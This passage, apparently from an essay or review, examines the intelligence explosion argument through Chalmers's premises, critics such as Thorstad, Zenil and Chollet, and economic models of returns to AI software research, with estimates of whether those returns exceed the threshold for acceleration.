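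The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson likewise knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects uses to follow once mathematicians have understood the new ideas, unless they leave that to AI as well. Understanding a proof, explaining it and deciding which question to ask next are all intellectual activities, and we can learn little about them from the number of solved problems.

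### Machines that build better machines

The third premise takes the argument from machines that are better than people to an intelligence explosion. Suppose that people build a machine 10% better than themselves at designing intelligent machines. Chalmers assumes that its best design will be at least 10% better than the best that people could have managed, and that the same holds for every later generation. He calls this the proportionality thesis. If AI++ has to be a hundred times better than people, 49 such generations are enough, because 1.1 to the 49th power is about 107.

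The thesis needs to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach ultraintelligence. Chalmers adds that the later generations should come quickly because their designers will run on hardware much faster than brains. But if the gains shrink from one generation to the next, the series can level off long before it reaches ultraintelligence.

The argument therefore depends on proportionality, and his support for it is weak. He observes that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed "nothing of importance". The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than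 he was without designing anything of the kind. Turing's computers also couldn't design other computers, so the example covers only one generation of design.

Thorstad is right about all of this. Chalmers himself claimed only a prima facie case, and he called diminishing returns, one of Thorstad's main themes, perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Thorstad disputes the growth in intelligence that an explosion would require, though he is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence and doesn't say that an explosion is physically impossible. He wants defenders of the explosion to take their claims "from bare possibility to scientific plausibility". Floridi demands the same, but Thorstad supports the demand with a much better argument.

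He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are cleverer and live deeper. Drug companies brought out more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put far more work into them, while the productivity of that work fell eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers with machines would not replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

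This last point undermines an argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which supposes that AI capacity had been doubling every 18 months on roughly constant effort. If so, improvement must get easier as systems get better, and growth becomes explosive once the systems improve themselves. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Twice the hardware also doesn't mean twice the intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

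Harder problems don't rule out accelerating progress, because the number of researchers can grow too. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but a company can copy a trained AI system onto as many chips as it can buy. Progress still accelerates if better systems increase the amount of research fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculate that growth could explode even with the declining productivity that Thorstad cites. *The limits to explosive growth* replies that they get this result only by making "a few mammoth assumptions", for instance about how freely the economy can accumulate what it needs.

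Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If the steps that take up nine tenths of a process's time became instant and the rest got no faster, the whole process would speed up only tenfold. For AI, the slow part may be building chip factories, supplying power or waiting for experiments.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts a number on the last of these. In his model, a researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random, and every test takes the same time however clever the researcher is. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of choosing a productive one is

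β + (1 − β) × r

A perfect researcher has β = 1 and always succeeds. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the perfect researcher is about five times as fast. This advantage never exceeds tenfold, however rare productive hypotheses become. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time when each test required slow physical work, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting.

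The tenfold limit follows from setting β at 0.1. If Luuk had supposed that ordinary researchers go straight to the best idea one time in a thousand, the limit would be a thousandfold. The model also rules out finding a quicker test, or one that checks many ideas at once, which is one of the main things clever researchers do. Still, Luuk is right that intelligence can't speed up a chemical reaction. His argument is strongest against the idea that a machine could go from AI research to superhuman biology in a few days. It is weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers, though they still take time and chips.

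Thorstad also points out that the computing power devoted to chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding has grown exponentially, while performance has improved only linearly. But whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. For an explosion, the relevant measure is how much a better system helps to build its successor.

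Physical limits are a stronger objection to endless growth than to ultraintelligence. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they can't shrink much more. But Chalmers's argument doesn't require growth to continue forever, and no known law limits intelligence to near the level of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and must be small enough at birth to pass through the birth canal.

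Thorstad argues generally that claims of sustained, accelerating growth are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence. He cites a 1960 model that extended the past trend in population growth and predicted that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date. Like Floridi's turkeys, the model is a warning against assuming that a trend will continue. But population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because they ran out of food or room. In Chalmers's terms, that is closer to a motivational defeater than to a failure of the mechanism.

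The hypothesis that Thorstad attacks is also demanding, since it requires machines to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Someone could accept all his objections and still expect ultraintelligence by Good's standard after several decades of ordinary progress. His objections count most against a sustained acceleration, where they shift the burden of proof. Chalmers describes a mechanism that contains no contradiction and breaks no known law, and some of its parts work, but he gives little reason to think that the conditions for an explosion hold.

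### The charge of faith

Some critics think there is no case for an intelligence explosion. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and his co-author classify beliefs in important but unseen things by their grounds (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011). They find neither rational argument nor observation behind belief in the Singularity, and conclude that those who hold it are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. They add that Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz, though religious, considered fideism little more than wishful thinking.

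The charge of faith was already too strong in 2011. The year before, Chalmers had published an argument with numbered premises, said which one he thought weakest, and listed the ways it might fail. Such an argument isn't an appeal to faith, even if one finds it unconvincing. The complaint about observation was fairer, because nobody had yet seen a machine do open-ended research better than people. Machines have since done so, at least in mathematics. The charge of faith still fits anyone who is certain that each improvement will lead to another for dozens of generations, because neither Chalmers's reasoning nor any observation supports that much confidence.

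### Learning from one's own output

A more technical objection is that a model can't improve by learning from itself. The mathematician and computer scientist Hector Zenil argued this in January 2026, and he and his colleagues have since revised the argument as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026).

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Call the present model's probabilities Q, and suppose that developers train a successor, with probabilities R, only on text that the present model has written. The standard training method then tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

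H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how varied the old model's text is, and the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the old model, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The ideal successor is therefore an exact copy of the old model, with no improvement, and nothing in the procedure defines what an improvement would be.

In practice the result is worse than a copy, because the successor learns from only a limited sample. A rare word missing from that sample is lost for good. In a simple version, each generation reproduces the frequencies in a sample of N items from the previous one, and a measure of diversity shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With samples of 100, half the diversity is gone after about 69 generations. Researchers call this degeneration model collapse.

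Correcting the error takes good data from outside, but surprisingly little may be enough. Suppose such data make up half of the training material in the first generation, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. The share falls towards zero, but with large enough samples the original error still disappears. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, half of the error never goes away. Zenil and colleagues therefore now reject the stronger claim that the outside share must always stay above some minimum.

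The correction doesn't have to come from people, either. A program that plays Go against itself produces all its own games, but the rules determine who wins. The proof checker Lean rejects a false step however confident the model is, and a computer can time a rewritten program to see whether it runs faster. Zenil and colleagues accept all of these as outside correction, along with scientific experiments. Their argument rules out self-improvement by pure imitation, which is not how laboratories try to improve their models. The mathematics results came from models that could practise against reliable checks.

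The rest of the objection concerns the checks themselves. The way chess is scored never needs to change, but a system that keeps extending its abilities into new fields needs new tests for them. If it also writes those tests, it may start to reward its own mistakes. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review experiments in which models criticise and rewrite their own answers. The gains usually stop after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the answers often get worse. In July they judged that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

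Zhang and colleagues connect this with an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought in the 1940s that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, but that above it construction could become "explosive". They propose that the corresponding threshold for language models is introspection, the ability to simulate their own workings and foresee what a change would do. Current models only partly have this ability.

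A program that rewrites itself alone may well need introspection, but it is less clear that a laboratory does. Engineers improve models by changing something and measuring the result. AI systems can do the same to copies of themselves, and they can read every weight in those copies from a file. So a lack of introspection may make each round slower and more wasteful without preventing improvement.

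### Is intelligence one quantity?

All three premises seem to assume that intelligence is something a system has more or less of, like height. Many critics think this assumption is the argument's basic mistake.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are more intelligent than people. He also sees no evidence that any of these dimensions extends without limit.

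François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that a mind's abilities are suited to a particular body and environment. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive. He added that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books and tools. He also argued that no individual has designed a mind better than their own, and that civilisation as a whole improves its abilities steadily rather than explosively.

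The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), would rather talk about power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same brains as their ancestors but much more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect to find few real tasks in which the limits of the human brain hold back performance. They predict AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

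Kelly's point is correct but barely affects Good's definition, which doesn't require a single scale. A runner who beats you at every distance is faster than you, even if the distances are never combined into one number. Likewise, a machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities if it beats them at each one. Chollet himself proposed a definition in 2019 that allows comparison: how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. Limits on each dimension of intelligence don't matter either, as long as they lie well above human level.

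Chalmers had anticipated this kind of objection and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated version requires only two abilities. Systems with more of the first, G, can build systems with proportionately more of it. Programming might be an example. The second, H, is an ability people care about, such as skill at science, that rises when G rises far enough. If both exist, G explodes, and H rises with it.

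An explosion in programming skill might not bring similar gains in diplomacy or practical wisdom, and Chalmers regards how strongly these abilities are connected as an open question. His best reply is that the machine needn't have the other abilities itself, so long as it can build systems that do. Engineers did this on a small scale with AlphaGo, a program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, though none of them could have beaten him themselves. But they had clear rules and a win condition to train it with, and nobody has those for practical wisdom.

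Even if Chollet is right that most human intelligence lies in civilisation's shared knowledge and division of labour, a large population of AI systems could have those too, and could share what one of them learns much faster than people can. Such a population would be more like a second civilisation than a lone genius. Chollet can still reply that human civilisation hasn't exploded, which brings the argument back to how quickly returns diminish.

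Narayanan and Kapoor raise the most interesting problem for the word "all" in Good's definition. If chance largely decides close elections, even a perfect forecaster would be only slightly better than a good human one. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, since a sensible child already plays it perfectly. No machine can far surpass people at such activities, so Good's definition is impossible to satisfy if read literally. A sensible reading leaves them out. It is unclear how many activities remain, but human mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so mathematics at least left plenty of room for a machine to do better.

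### The premises as empirical questions

When Chalmers wrote, people could only argue about the three premises, because no machine came near meeting any of them. Researchers can now test the first two by giving people and machines the same work. To test whether machines can surpass people, they have to compare the two one activity at a time, and a result in mathematics doesn't settle the matter for law or medicine. They also need some agreement on which activities count, which no experiment can provide.

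The third premise has also become partly empirical, since AI systems now help to build their successors. Researchers can estimate how much progress a given increase in research effort produces, whether that amount is falling, and how much of the work is still held up waiting for people, chips or experiments. A laboratory can check whether proportionality held between its last two models, though no one can observe in advance whether it will last for 49 generations.

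## The mathematics of self-improvement: when progress accelerates and when it fades

Whether a self-improvement loop will run away depends on what Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", so this is the quantity researchers need to measure. When an AI system uses its abilities to improve its own hardware or software, the return is the extra ability it gains, which it can put into the next improvement.

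He described three cases, borrowing the multiplication factor k from Fermi's nuclear pile. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In many search problems, each equal step in performance takes several times more computing than the last, so the return might grow only as the logarithm of the work. A million units of work would then yield about 14 units, and reinvesting those 14 would raise the next return by one part in a million. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that has long grown roughly exponentially. If k is far above 1, the result is an intelligence explosion. The argument for this case is that human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to use scientific advances to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an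 AI system could.

Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could calculate the answer yet. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns, so that historical evidence could count against it. Economists have since written down many such curves, using equations they had developed for ordinary research.

### Research that gets harder

AI that helps to improve AI creates a feedback loop, but a feedback loop alone doesn't make progress accelerate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain why with a simple system in which 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is added to the input. The input therefore grows by 2 units, or 1%. When the input reaches 400 units, 1% growth takes 4 units, so output must have doubled to 40 to keep growth at 1%. If output has risen only to 30, growth slows to 0.75%,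 and if it has risen to 50, growth speeds up to 1.25%.

In AI research the output is better software. Most models of it use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, which is 1 today and will be 2 when the same work takes half the compute. A′ is the speed at which A rises, and L is the amount of research labour. Jones's equation is

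A′ = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ stands for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in Luuk's model, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would raise A by the same percentage every year. If β were 1, the team would add the same amount every year, so A would go from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and its percentage growth would keep falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from the training data, and correcting the balance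 between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

With a team of fixed size, growth slows whenever β is above 0, which is the algebraic version of Thorstad's fishing pond analogy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion doesn't follow if diminishing returns are strong enough.

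### The threshold

The equation changes when software can do the research itself. Suppose that AI systems have taken over all of it, and that the laboratory keeps the same chips, with computing power C. When the software becomes twice as efficient, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

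A′/A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Since δ and C are fixed, whether growth speeds up or slows down depends only on λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research, so the condition for acceleration is r > 1.

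This r is the same as the number of doublings. Without duplication, A depends on all the research effort to date, and doubling that effort doubles A 1/β times. If β is 0.5, for example, A doubles twice, so r is 2. With duplication, r is the ratio of software's growth rate to that of research effort, so if research effort grows by 1% a month, software improves by r% a month. In Tadepalli's financial terms, when r is above the threshold of 1, each doubling of research effort more than pays for the next.

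In this model, whether AI research could run away depends on whether one number is larger than 1. Either answer is logically possible, but only one is true for a given laboratory at a given time.

To see how much r matters, suppose that nobody duplicates work and that the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r) and divides the time to the next doubling by the same factor.

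| r | 1st doubling | 4th doubling | 7th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | About 52 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 29 months | 71 months | 174 months | About 53 years |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient. They take less than four and a half years at r = 1.5 and more than a working lifetime at r = 0.7. At r = 0.7, progress slows, with each doubling taking longer than the last, but A still grows without limit. A system whose gains halve with every round instead approaches a fixed limit.

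Close to the threshold, the difference is much smaller. Ten doublings take about 92 months at r = 1.1 and 174 months at r = 0.9, even though the doublings keep getting shorter in the first case and longer in the second. Since current estimates of r are not far from 1, which side of the threshold AI research is on may matter less for the first thousandfold improvement than the debate suggests.

### What the simple model leaves out

 

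The step from better software to more research assumes that extra AI researchers are useful even without extra chips for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case in which research labour and compute are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The loop then fades, however many AI researchers the laboratory can run. If its chips can handle only 50 experiments a week and its researchers already produce 50 good ideas a week, doubling the number of researchers helps little. In Jones's equation, λ would fall as A rose, which would lower r.

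The assumption of fixed chips is too pessimistic in another way, because companies keep buying more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which uses the same threshold, calls the model highly simplistic but considers it conservative on this point. If compute grows steadily and r is below 1, software progress settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute instead of fading. At r = 0.7, compute growth of 10% a year would sustain software growth of about 23% a year. This progress could continue for as long as people kept building chips, but it would not be a software intelligence explosion.

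The model also assumes that AI does all the research. The effect of partial automation is easier to see if we write the growth equation as A′ = kA^p, where k is a constant and p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when p > 1, which is the same condition as r > 1. (Some papers, including Ord's, use r for the exponent p.) Cunningham and colleagues split p into two parts: 1 − β, the direct effect of existing software on the search for more, and the feedback through AI's contribution to research, which they calculate by multiplying the strengths of the links in the loop.

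As an invented example, suppose β is 0.6 and λ is 0.7. If AI does all the research, p is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and progress accelerates. If people still do enough of it that only half of each software improvement carries through to research, p is 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75, and progress slows. Easing a single bottleneck can therefore raise p from below the threshold to above it.

Any of these strengths may change. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a loop could accelerate for a while and then run into a bottleneck. Ord adds that a value above 1 over some range is evidence of a coming explosion but can't confirm it, because returns may fall later. Returns may also rise, so a value below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion.

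### Faster than exponential, but never vertical

When p is above 1, the equation A′ = kA^p predicts that A will grow faster and faster and become infinite on a definite date. In the example with r = 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, 9.5 months, 7.6 months and so on, and the endless series adds up to only about 58 months. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line called an asymptote. The 1960 population model that Thorstad cites has the same feature.

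Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in this way. Most writers apply it to any growth that keeps accelerating, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. They expect the equation to stop fitting before it reaches that point. Whether acceleration has to lead towards an asymptote still matters, because a critic who finds the asymptote absurd may otherwise reject the acceleration too.

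Ord shows that the two can come apart. His example is

A′ = A log A

If A′ = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises as A rises, so A grows faster than any exponential. The logarithm of A doubles when A goes from 10 to 100, from 100 to 10,000, and from 10,000 to 100 million, and each of these steps takes the same time. A therefore squares itself at regular intervals, but it is still finite on every future date. With A′ = A², by contrast, each doubling of A takes half as long as the last, so A becomes infinite in a finite time.

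The general test for an asymptote is whether the total time taken by all the small gains is finite. If A rises at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). So there is an asymptote if f(A) stays above zero and the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity is finite.

Ord suggests that A log A might arise in practice if A is the number of AI researchers and each one gets a little help from the others, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. He admits that such formulas fall in a narrow range between exponential growth and an asymptote, and that a small amount of duplicated work could move the process out of that range. The range becomes much wider once the model accounts for the time each improvement takes.

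### Why generation time matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with each slight improvement in software immediately helping with research. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can work on the next one.

The equation A′ = A² shows the difference. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously, with time measured in years, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the same rule works in yearly rounds instead, each round adds A² to A, so A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows very fast but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

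Ord proves that, when improvement comes in rounds, there is a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times, added together without end, come to a finite total
- the gains, added together without end, exceed every limit

An idea from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, illustrates the first condition. Suppose that AI systems work on making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years.

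Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used slightly different figures. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he reasoned that an artificial research community as large as the human one would shorten the halving time to two years. His equations reached infinity in less than five years at the highest rate of spending he considered, and in a little over 21 years at a hundredth of that rate. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down. At the middle rate, they reached infinity after about 11 years, but he predicted only that the artificial research community would grow at least a hundredfold.

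Both versions assume that computers don't get any harder to improve. In Jones's equation, this means β is 0 and r is infinite. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 2 years, the infinite series of doublings takes nearly ten years instead of four.

An asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total to stay finite. If the generations take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total eventually passes any number, so no asymptote is possible. Larger gains don't help by themselves, because, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) observes, a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next.

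But whether a process has an asymptote is a poor guide to how dramatic its growth is. Ord compares two processes that both start at A = 1. In the first, the rounds shorten as above and each one multiplies A by 2^A, which produces no asymptote. In the second, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A, but there is an asymptote. After just over two years, A has 620 digits in the first process and is only about 3 in the second, which takes about a century to become infinite. For planning, the early rounds matter much more than whether the curve ever becomes vertical.

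If each of Chalmers's 49 generations is 10% better than the last and takes a year to produce, the whole sequence takes 49 years. Growth is then exponential at a constant 10% a year, so his proportionality thesis by itself produces no acceleration. The acceleration comes from shortening the time between generations. If each generation takes 10% less time than the one before, all 49 take just under ten years, and the total stays under ten years however many more follow.

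Real generation times can't shrink like this forever. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffolding within seconds, but the underlying model stays the same, so Ord expects these gains to run out quickly. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times considerably, but training runs, experiments and factories each need some minimum time.

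If no round can take less than a month, Chalmers's 49 generations take about 11.3 years instead of just under ten, so this limit hardly delays the first hundredfold improvement. After that, it holds gains to 10% a month, so A grows a little more than threefold every year and its growth no longer accelerates. Ord finds a path of this sort plausible, in which progress starts at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles into much faster exponential growth, and finally levels off.

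### How far the curve goes before it bends

Floridi meant his turkeys to show that growth which looks exponential eventually levels off. Davidson and colleagues, who build these models, agree that accelerating growth is always just one part of an S-curve, and they give the human population as an example. It was about 200 million in the year 0 and then doubled five times, in roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has since slowed. The population was about 6.4 billion in 2000 and has risen by only about 30% in the 26 years since. A prediction in 1900 that growth would eventually slow would have been correct, but the population still quadrupled over the next century.

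One can put the ceiling into the equation. Let K be the highest level that A can reach:

A′ = kA^p × (1 − A/K)

When p = 1, this is the logistic curve that Floridi gives, and the percentage growth rate falls from the start. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises until A reaches (p − 1)/p of the ceiling K, then falls. In the example with r = 1.5 and no duplication, p is 4/3, so the percentage growth rate rises until A reaches a quarter of K.

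If the ceiling is ten times the starting level, the growth rate peaks at only 13% above its initial value, and hardly anyone would notice the explosion. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, progress accelerates until the software is 250,000 times as efficient and growing 47 times as fast as at the beginning. Both curves are sigmoids with the same r, so the sigmoid objection succeeds only if the ceiling, K, is low. The critic has to show this, and anyone who predicts a large explosion has to show that K is high.

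Ord lists several possible limits on self-improvement. Even the best software can do only so much on a given chip, and neural networks may fall short of the best software. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills. The process could also stall early because of a weakness in the system that started it. So an intelligence explosion needn't end anywhere near perfect intelligence, and two explosions needn't end at the same level.

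Progress also doesn't have to keep accelerating to be disruptive. If AI made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that speed, people would have to absorb a decade of ordinary progress every year. The size of this first jump depends on how many AI researchers there are when they take over and how fast they work, not on the value of r.

### Efficiency and intelligence

These models describe explosive growth in efficiency. When A has risen a thousandfold, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the equation doesn't imply that any of them is more intelligent. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion".

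He thinks it may still be a useful lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more capable, and presumably would whenever that was the better use of their effort. But this assumes they are able to. Tadepalli objects that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If some research tasks are beyond a system's abilities, running more copies of it won't complete them, which is why his own model has separate conditions for efficiency and capability.

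Even an infinite score can mean less than it seems to. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes on a task and finally makes none, this measure becomes infinite. That means only that the system now gets every answer right on that task, as a pocket calculator nearly does on addition.

Unlimited efficiency would achieve much more than this, because many problems can be solved with enough computation. Ord doubts that it would be enough for every kind of intellectual work, since today's training methods work best where a program can score the answers. A laboratory could have r well above 1 and run a million AI researchers, and still lack a machine that drafts contracts better than a good lawyer.

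## Estimates of whether the conditions for an explosion hold

To find out whether r is above the threshold of 1, researchers need to know how fast software has improved and how fast the research effort behind it has grown. There are few good public records of either for the leading AI companies, so the earliest estimates came from kinds of software with better-documented histories.

### What past research has yielded

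Chess programs have the best records because each new version gets a score from rated games. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r at about 0.83 for Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is possible. The 90% intervals for other software are much wider: 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning, and 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources. Only SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, have an interval entirely above 1, from 1.28 to 6.90.

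Even for chess, Erdil and colleagues call the evidence weak, because they couldn't separate the effect of research effort from that of other things that rose at the same time. They also found that a common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort, probably overstates the returns for chess by a good deal. Several later estimates for AI use that shortcut, because researchers have only an average rate of progress for most AI software, not yearly figures.

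More estimates followed in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared rates of progress in several areas of software with the growth of research effort, and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden arrived at 1.2, using data from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, made separate estimates for vision and language models. Tadepalli lists the results side by side:

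| Estimate | Software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None | 1 to 4 |

The figure for language models, which seems the most favorable to an explosion, depends on a crude measure of effort, the number of published papers on language processing. That count misses work in other fields that language models draw on. For example, they use residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of the network and owe a lot to research on computer vision.

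Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate using OpenAI's own inputs since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute accounts for roughly two thirds of the research budget, and with that weight, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Over the same period, language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. Efficiency grew slightly more slowly than effort, so r is about 0.96. Their two estimates for the same kind of software thus fall on opposite sides of the threshold, depending on how they measure effort. The second measure omits academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r.

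Even with better data, Jones's equation might not apply to an automated laboratory. He wrote it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. An automated laboratory might increase its research workforce a thousandfold in a few years, and nobody has tested the equation on growth that fast.

### Two conditions instead of one

All these estimates assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, who works at the research institute GovAI, rejects this assumption. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, which he calls its capability, and only people can do the rest. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. The number of people and chips stays fixed.

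If efficiency rises without limit but α stays where it is, the human tasks hold everything up. All the people can move to those tasks, but research capacity still can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the capacity of the human staff working alone. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. At σ = 0 it can't at all, so AI that does 90% of the tasks can raise research capacity at most tenfold. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370-fold. In both cases there is a ceiling, and as ideas get harder to find, progress under a fixed ceiling slows down.

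Rising capability with fixed efficiency fails to produce an explosion for a different reason. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of 3,000 more. If those systems learn new tasks, the same AI labour is spread across more work, and the laboratory's total capacity never exceeds that of 4,000 people. With the same chips, the AI workforce grows only if the systems become more efficient.

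A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return on research, like r. Efficiency returns are r itself, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the formula doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns must be above 1, and the lower one eventually determines how fast AI improves.

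He uses "capability" more narrowly than usual. If an AI system starts to write better code at the same cost, he counts that as a gain in efficiency, because coding was already a task it could do. In his model, quality and quantity are still interchangeable within a single task, but no longer across AI research as a whole.

### Efficiency returns

The relevant efficiency is the cost of running a trained model, since that determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate based on the prices of models that anyone can download. By this estimate, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

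The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency. Two are similar to the first. The compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard fell about 2.7-fold a year for language models and about 2.5-fold a year for computer vision. The third comes from researchers who retrained old types of network with and without particular innovations. Most of the gains they found depended on the size of the model, and the gains that did not depend on size came to only about 9% a year.

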